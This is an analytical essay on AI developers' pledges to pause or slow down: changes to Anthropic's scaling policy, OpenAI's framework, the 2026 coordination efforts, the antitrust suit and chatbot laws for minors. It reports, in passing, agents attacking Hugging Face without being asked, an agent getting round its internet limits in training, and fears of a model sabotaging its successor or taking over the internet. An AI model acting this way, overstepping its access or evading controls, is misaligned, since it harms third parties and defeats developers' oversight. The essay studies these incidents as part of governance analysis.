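In the 2023 text, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, but that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company cites the others' low standards to justify its own. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises the company,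 so the pledge did not bind the company as a law or contract would.

### Exceptions before 2026

Anthropic weakened the pledge before withdrawing it. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security and that security wasn't ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2023, it had refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Now it reasoned that in such a case it would add little to the risk itself. If it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

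Anthropic had also found its original tests hard to carry out. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of testing three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also reported that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins confidently. These lapses were small, but the problem with the margin is more serious, because a company must be able to measure a threshold to pause at it reliably.

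### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". But it says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

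The change is clearest for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 2.2 required such a model to have at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing it. Version 3.0 recommends that the industry protect against the most capable states, while Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security.

An appendix about competitors still contains a promise to delay. The promise applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The table shows the three situations in which Anthropic makes a promise and the one in which it makes none.

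| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay its own until its protections are at least as good as theirs overall |
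| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise |

A delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In April 2026, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the same three situations and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others, which leaves a pause to its discretion.

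By July, Anthropic had also redefined "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. A model that kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down wouldn't qualify under the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without it.

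### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others released models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and promote the public good. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

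The argument resembles Polborn's model of a weakest-link risk, in which one developer's extra restraint achieves nothing while another remains reckless. But Anthropic also worries that terrorists could steal its weights, or that one of its models could sabotage the training of its successor. Those harms would come from Anthropic's own work, so a pause could prevent them whatever other developers did.

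### How much the new promise constrains

The obvious criticism is that a promise that lapses under competition constrains little, because competition is what tempts a company to break it. A developer stands to lose much more by waiting when a rival is close behind than when it has a large lead, and version 3.0 lets Anthropic go ahead when a rival is close. If the leading developers stay within a few months of one another, Anthropic will rarely have a lead that requires it to delay, and it decides for itself whether it has one.

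Anthropic has also changed how it handles doubt. Under version 2.2, if it couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to be cautious and act as though the model had passed it. Under the appendix on competitors, it has no obligation to delay if it is in doubt about its rivals.

The timing of the change doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It may have dropped its rule because the rule was about to become burdensome, but a company that sincerely believed pausing alone would do harm would also want to change the rule before it applied. Passing that threshold wouldn't have forced a pause if Anthropic had the required security and could show that it had reduced the risks.

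The new policy still makes it harder for Anthropic to relax its precautions quietly. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models already pose, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the decision, which otherwise rests with the chief executive and one other officer. These rules wouldn't prevent the company from relaxing its precautions without a good reason, though doing so would be embarrassing.

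The comparison should also account for the weakness of the 2023 pledge. Rivals could give an unconditional promise little weight if they expected Anthropic to rewrite it under pressure, and Anthropic did rewrite it before ever having to stop alone. Still, the old policy seems to have changed behaviour without a pause. Anthropic credits it with pushing teams to finish safety work they might have put off. Some of that pressure presumably came from the prospect of having to stop, and published goals don't create that prospect.

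A weaker pledge may also affect legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers who base rules on what leading companies already promise may now have less to draw on, though this is conjecture.

### When a lone pause helps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some period a careful developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival has a 6 per cent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 7.9 per cent (1 − 0.98 × 0.94). If the careful developer pauses, only the rival's risk remains, so the pause makes the world safer unless it raises that risk from 6 per cent to more than 7.9 per cent.

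A pause might raise a rival's risk if customers and investors moved to the rival and enabled it to train faster, or if the rival lost safety methods it would otherwise have copied. It might also lower that risk if the rival had been hurrying only to keep up.

The case for pausing alone is weaker when the developer is already very safe. If the careful developer's risk were only 0.5 per cent, a pause would do harm if it raised the rival's risk above 6.5 per cent. But the 2023 pledge required a pause only when Anthropic's safeguards weren't good enough, and a company with inadequate safeguards can't easily argue that its models add almost nothing to the danger.

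Evidence about how a pause affects the developer that pauses and its rivals would settle the disagreement. Researchers could compare rivals' training schedules, release dates and safety testing before and after one company slowed down. A single case wouldn't show much, because companies plan releases months ahead and may change them for unrelated reasons. Companies' internal records of why they changed their plans would be better evidence.

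How quickly a paused developer would fall behind in safety research also matters. When Anthropic announced the first policy, it said it had consistently found that working with the most capable models was essential to developing new safety methods. Anthropic has an interest in believing this because it sells such models, but the claim may well be true. A paused developer would keep its existing models, so a three-month delay would probably do little damage to its research, but a three-year delay could leave it studying systems that nobody used any more.

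### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. In the April 2025 version, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

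Under this clause, OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system. Under its own appendix, Anthropic has to delay a highly capable model only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or have strong safeguards. If neither company can tell what its rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, but Anthropic has not promised to wait. This difference is limited because Anthropic still promises some protections whatever its rivals do, and both companies can rewrite their policies.

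OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents a complete collapse of standards, but they can still fall a long way because the least careful developer determines how low the others may go. Asking whether each adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk doesn't help much either. Suppose a reckless release creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and four other developers could each relax its standards in a way that adds an independent 2 per cent risk. The first to relax raises the total by only 1.8 percentage points, and each later one by slightly less, but after all four the total is 17 per cent. Each developer could reasonably call its own contribution small, just as each of the million users in the earlier example could.

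### What rivals can see

In a stag hunt, a promise to hold back if others do can work, but only if each developer knows that the others are complying. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, all of them careful, and each has an 80 per cent chance of convincing Anthropic that it is. The chance that all four succeed is only 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If every developer made the same promise, they might all be willing to hold back but still go ahead because they couldn't prove their willingness to one another.

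A rule like OpenAI's, which keeps safeguards in place until a rival relaxes its own, avoids this problem but is vulnerable to false alarms. Suppose two developers each relax their safeguards whenever they believe the other has, and each has a 5 per cent chance every month of wrongly believing so. After the first mistake, the other developer sees a real relaxation and copies it. The chance that both still have their full safeguards after a year is 29 per cent (0.95²⁴), compared with 89 per cent if the monthly chance of a mistake is 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore important.

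Anthropic hopes developers will invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check, and its risk reports are an attempt at this. For some reports, outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company will see a nearly complete version and publish their criticisms. Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Even then, the Trust can accept a private review.

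Rivals would learn about Anthropic from these reviews without Anthropic learning anything about them. Developers may also disagree about what counts as a good argument for safety, so one company's evidence may not satisfy another. Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose arguments are good enough.

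## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

A developer that won't pause alone might still pause if its rivals do. Between July and November 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down together. Anthropic and OpenAI also held back some of their work, but neither could make a rival do the same. In September, four consumers sued over what they called an illegal agreement.

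### The employees' statement

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, after which AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They added that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

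The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They named no speed, date or level of capability, so people who wanted a halt could sign alongside people who only wanted the option of one. A week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered a definition: controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

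John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. It matters in a stag hunt, where a company that would gladly hold back goes ahead because it thinks no other company is willing to. The statement showed researchers at each company that many of their counterparts elsewhere were worried too. It was weaker evidence of what the companies would do, because most signatories don't decide when their employer trains a model.

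### Amodei's three steps

Amodei, who does make such decisions, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

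Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast. That is a fair criticism of the predicted timing and scale of the damage, but the July attack is well documented.

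He proposed three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
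- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considered them essential for verifying any promise to slow down.

Amodei also explained why he now supported an idea that he thought had made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have achieved little. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

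### Support from rivals, but not from governments

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, and said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. Martin added that both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. The drop suggests that investors didn't expect a slowdown to be good for business.

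According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got round the limits on its internet access during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Because the pause followed a failure at OpenAI, it is weak evidence that Amodei's essay or Anthropic's promise had influenced the company. But it shows that a leading developer can temporarily stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals.

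### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

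The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

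The more convincingly developers promise one another to hold back, the more their promises look like an illegal agreement. A developer that slows down without consulting anyone avoids this problem, since Section 1 covers only agreements. US antitrust law also generally allows companies to lobby together for regulation, even regulation that would limit competition.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and sincerity may not be much of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that the Sherman Act assumes competition is beneficial and that exceptions are up to Congress.

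The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement about speed. Altman can agree with an essay without agreeing to delay a product, and sharing safety methods or admitting evaluators doesn't necessarily slow anything down. The plaintiffs also have to show a loss. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a possible harm to paid subscribers, who would presumably get less for their money if the products improved more slowly. But Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, four days after the plaintiffs filed, so it would be hard to work out how much better the products would have been without an agreement.

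A subscriber can lose from a slowdown that is good for the world. For example, a slowdown might cost 100 million subscribers $10 each in lost quality, or $1 billion in total, and lower the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $2 billion, or 25 cents for each of 8 billion people. Each subscriber would be $9.75 worse off, while the world would gain $1 billion overall. If the slowdown lowered the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the benefit would be $200 million, which is less than the subscribers' losses.

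This reverses the usual pattern with chatbots, in which the user benefits and others share the risks. An antitrust court would look mainly at the $1 billion, because it considers the effects on competition and customers, not whether the world became safer.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A broad exemption could give companies cover to agree on prices or delay products that threaten their profits. A narrower one could let them discuss only incidents, safety tests and capability limits, with a government official present. That would make abuse harder, though agreeing to limit capabilities would still restrict competition.

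### The White House accord

Eleven days after the plaintiffs filed, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

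The accord went beyond Amodei's proposal in one respect, by including Meta and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps President Trump's anger, which may matter to firms that depend on government contracts or export licences. But two weeks earlier Trump had opposed slowing down, so a company that merely trained its next model faster would have little reason to expect his disapproval.

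The accord probably doesn't help the companies much in court either. The plaintiffs had argued that no agency compelled the companies to coordinate, and a voluntary accord doesn't change that.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

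Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company now uses computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research inside Anthropic had continued and would make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News reports in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also kept selling its products and released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, but it held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

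Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. The finished model will be delayed less than pretraining, however, because the smaller-scale research and any improvements the company makes to its training plan while it waits will make up some of the lost time.

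The delay is still a stronger commitment than Anthropic's earlier ones. In February, the company made no promise to wait if a close rival had weak safeguards. In June, it offered to slow down only if every rival did, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep. In November, Anthropic waited without setting any condition on its rivals.

### A speed limit for self-improvement

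Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research to make future models more capable, although the company can still use the model for safety and security work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

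How much such a rule would slow development depends on how long each new model takes to build. Suppose each new model helps build the next one, and one round of this work takes T days. If the rule adds a wait of w days to each round, and no useful research gets done during the wait, a developer can complete at most 365/(T + w) rounds a year.

| Length of a round without the wait | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
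|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 a year | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

While people still do much of the work and a round takes half a year, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If AI shortened a round to five days, a 14-day wait would cut the number of rounds by nearly three quarters, and a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four a year. The rule is therefore aimed at a runaway process that hasn't happened yet, and has little effect on Anthropic in the meantime.

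The effect would be weaker than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. The rule also limits how often a model can improve its successor, but not how large each improvement is. Developers might even avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements too small to count as significant advances. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Making a model better at finding bugs in its own training code, for instance, could serve safety or capabilities research.

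### The law Amodei wants

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to turn into law. Developers would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally, or release it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly, submit to tests by the government or licensed auditors, and accept embedded evaluators. Under the fifth principle, a regulator could stop a company from training or releasing a model above a certain level of capability if its safeguards weren't good enough. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but preferred this approach.

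The power to block training matters because some of the danger arises before release. OpenAI hadn't released the model whose agents attacked Hugging Face, so a law that covered only products on sale wouldn't have applied to it. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the federal rules.

None of this would halt AI development. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Representative Greg Casar disagrees, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

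thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a successful company's safety practices to attract employees and customers. He says he has seen this happen when job candidates told other companies why they had chosen Anthropic. But thezvi points out that Anthropic's success also encourages rivals to build powerful AI faster, which is a bad bargain if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. His examples show that companies imitate one another's practices, but not that the imitation reduces risk by more than the extra speed adds.

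### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI statement. *People must remain in control of the future* proposed two principles. The first was that there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second was that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

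The statement describes the same problem as the race models. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They wanted shared standards so that a more careful company wouldn't fall behind.

Such standards need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of a text that actually occur the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

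PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure, even though the information was commercially sensitive.

According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models both give a word a 1 in 16 chance. One that treats the word as a single piece has a perplexity of 16 on it, while one that splits it in half and gives each half a 1 in 4 chance has a perplexity of 4, though its prediction is no better. Developers could solve this by agreeing on a test text and measuring prediction per character.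 Even then, a model that predicts text no better than its predecessor might be far better at hacking, because later training and better tools can also improve its abilities.

OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that exceeded them. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post quoted in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal commits OpenAI to very little until someone sets numerical limits. Amodei's plan is more specific and gives a regulator the power to enforce it.

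### Would China overtake?

Amodei estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay is 12 to 23 per cent of that, so it wouldn't end the lead. But in September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, which would use up the whole lead. If the US slowed down by that much and China didn't, Chinese developers would reach the dangerous level first, and the world would have gained only 6 to 12 months.

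Amodei therefore needs China to slow down as well, by agreement or otherwise. He supports both talks on safety and export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. These policies conflict, because a government that sees safety talks as part of an effort to hold it back has less reason to trust them. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

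China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of AI, and a slower race among American developers might reduce the pressure on Chinese ones. In the autumn, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

### Who gains from the rules?

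Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would protect large companies from new ones. Even a rule that is the same for everybody can have this effect. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million.

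Amodei's proposals apply only to companies whose AI is at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms. They would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up, which is the competitor an established company would most like to stop. Exempting newcomers would weaken the rules, however, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. As a compromise, the government could pay for the evaluators.

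Public payment would also help address the objection that evaluators have financial ties to the companies they assess. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It adds that METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. An evaluator that Anthropic pays and can replace has a reason to avoid offending it, though these ties don't show that anyone has softened a report.

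The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulators. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation openly. His argument is only partly convincing, because a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei supported letting states go further, so public criticism may have had some effect.

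### Anthropic's commercial motives

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can gain from a limit only if its rivals must obey it too, because that makes it harder for them to catch up. The suspicion of self-interest therefore applies more to Amodei's proposals for coordination and legislation than to the November delay, which gave rivals a chance to catch up.

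Tech Trenches suspects that the delay was mainly good publicity, since Amodei announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the delay. Investors could also have read about the delay before the essay appeared, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its share sale documents, filed on 26 October, as something that might reduce its revenue and let competitors gain ground.

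That filing is the best evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. The filing is much weaker evidence of the delay's length, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start and how firm that plan was.

Profit and sincere concern could both have influenced these decisions, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. The companies' behavior when restraint requires a large sacrifice will be more informative. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If he is right, Anthropic sacrificed far more than a company does by waiting 14 days.

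### Which promises can outsiders check?

The steps taken in 2026 differ in how much they changed and in who can tell whether a company has kept its word.

| Step | Change in conduct | Who can check | Effect on a rival that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them; OpenAI promised to | The evaluators, as long as the company gives them access | None |
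| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI reports that it stopped work on its most capable models | Mainly OpenAI | None |
| White House accord | Unclear | An external auditor at each company | None beyond political pressure |
| Anthropic's delay | Later start to pretraining; staff moved to safety | Investors can hold Anthropic to what it told them, but not to the exact dates | None |
| 14-day wait | A trial at Anthropic | Evaluators, if they can see how staff use new models | None |
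| OpenAI's published perplexity | More information about its progress | Others can compare results if they agree on a method | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | None until Congress passes it | Regulators and licensed auditors | Legally binding in the US |

Embedded evaluators could make several other promises easier to check. Someone with an employee's access could see the original training schedule, the new one and the records of which models staff used during the 14 days. If Anthropic let its evaluators publish those dates, its rivals wouldn't have to rely on the company's own account.

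It is harder to say whether the frontier as a whole has slowed down. Google, whose AI chief had supported Amodei in September, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic kept releasing models too. But companies may have trained these models before anyone promised anything, so the releases can't show whether training has slowed since. A slowdown would show up only later, as longer gaps or smaller improvements between models, and technical setbacks could produce the same pattern.

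Voluntary steps can't deal with a developer that refuses to take them, and its refusal will make it harder for the others to justify their own sacrifice to shareholders. Amodei acknowledged this in September, when he wrote that regulation covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He was writing about American companies, because Congress can't compel a Chinese developer to wait 90 days.

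## Laws, liability and taxes that would shift the cost

A law can bind developers that would never restrict a feature or slow down voluntarily. Whether it helps depends on which harms it covers, who ends up paying, how many useful products it takes off the market and how easily companies can avoid it. The newest laws mostly protect children who use chatbots or require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Lawsuits and taxes could make companies pay for other harms, but only where someone can trace the harm to a company or measure the activity that causes it.

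### Rules for companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban companies from offering virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18 and require explicit parental consent for children under 14, according to CGTN (2026). Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) adds that these services can't generate content for minors that might encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotions. Companies must also assess their products' safety and take measures against addiction.

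China's rules for AI companions cover only services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They exclude customer-service bots, but people also confide in general-purpose assistants, and it is less clear when those assistants provide "ongoing emotional interaction".

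The rules have already affected products. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents before the rules took effect. Some harmless characters were presumably removed along with any that encouraged dependence. The withdrawals don't show whether users became less dependent or just moved to another service.

A foreign company can't escape such rules by moving if it wants Chinese customers, but a Chinese company may be able to keep selling the same companion abroad. The draft version didn't cover products aimed at overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

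Rogers (2026) reports that California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to block sexually explicit content for under-age users, remind them that the answers come from a machine and suggest breaks. None of these duties limits what the chatbot stores. The law also requires companies to respond to signs of a crisis, and PYMNTS notes that this raises questions about privacy and how long to keep data. To notice that a teenager is in danger, a company may have to store and analyse more of the teenager's conversations.

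### A limit on memory for minors

The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which Senator Ed Markey introduced in the US Senate in March, would directly restrict chatbots' memory of minors. It would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules on how chatbots personalize their answers to minors. To personalize those answers, a chatbot could use personal data only from the current session, and the FTC would limit how old that data could be. In a very long conversation, the chatbot might therefore have to disregard the beginning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, supports the bill. According to EPIC (2026), a Senate committee was due to consider it on 5 August.

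A teenager's chatbot would in effect start afresh in each conversation. It couldn't build up a profile that made it more flattering, or bring up a family secret in a message to a teacher months later. But a student with dyslexia would have to explain how they like to read every time.

The bill's limit on using old data to shape answers also creates a safety risk. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she feels hopeless, and on Thursday asks a question about medicines that would otherwise seem harmless. A chatbot with memory could connect the two. The bill lets companies process earlier messages to address a risk of harm, but the limit on shaping answers has no such exception. As drafted, the bill might allow the company to notice the connection but not allow the chatbot to act on it. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a narrow exception.

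The developer would bear much of the financial cost, because the bill also bans advertising to minors and training on their data. But the developer might respond by offering minors a worse free service, which would shift part of the burden to them.

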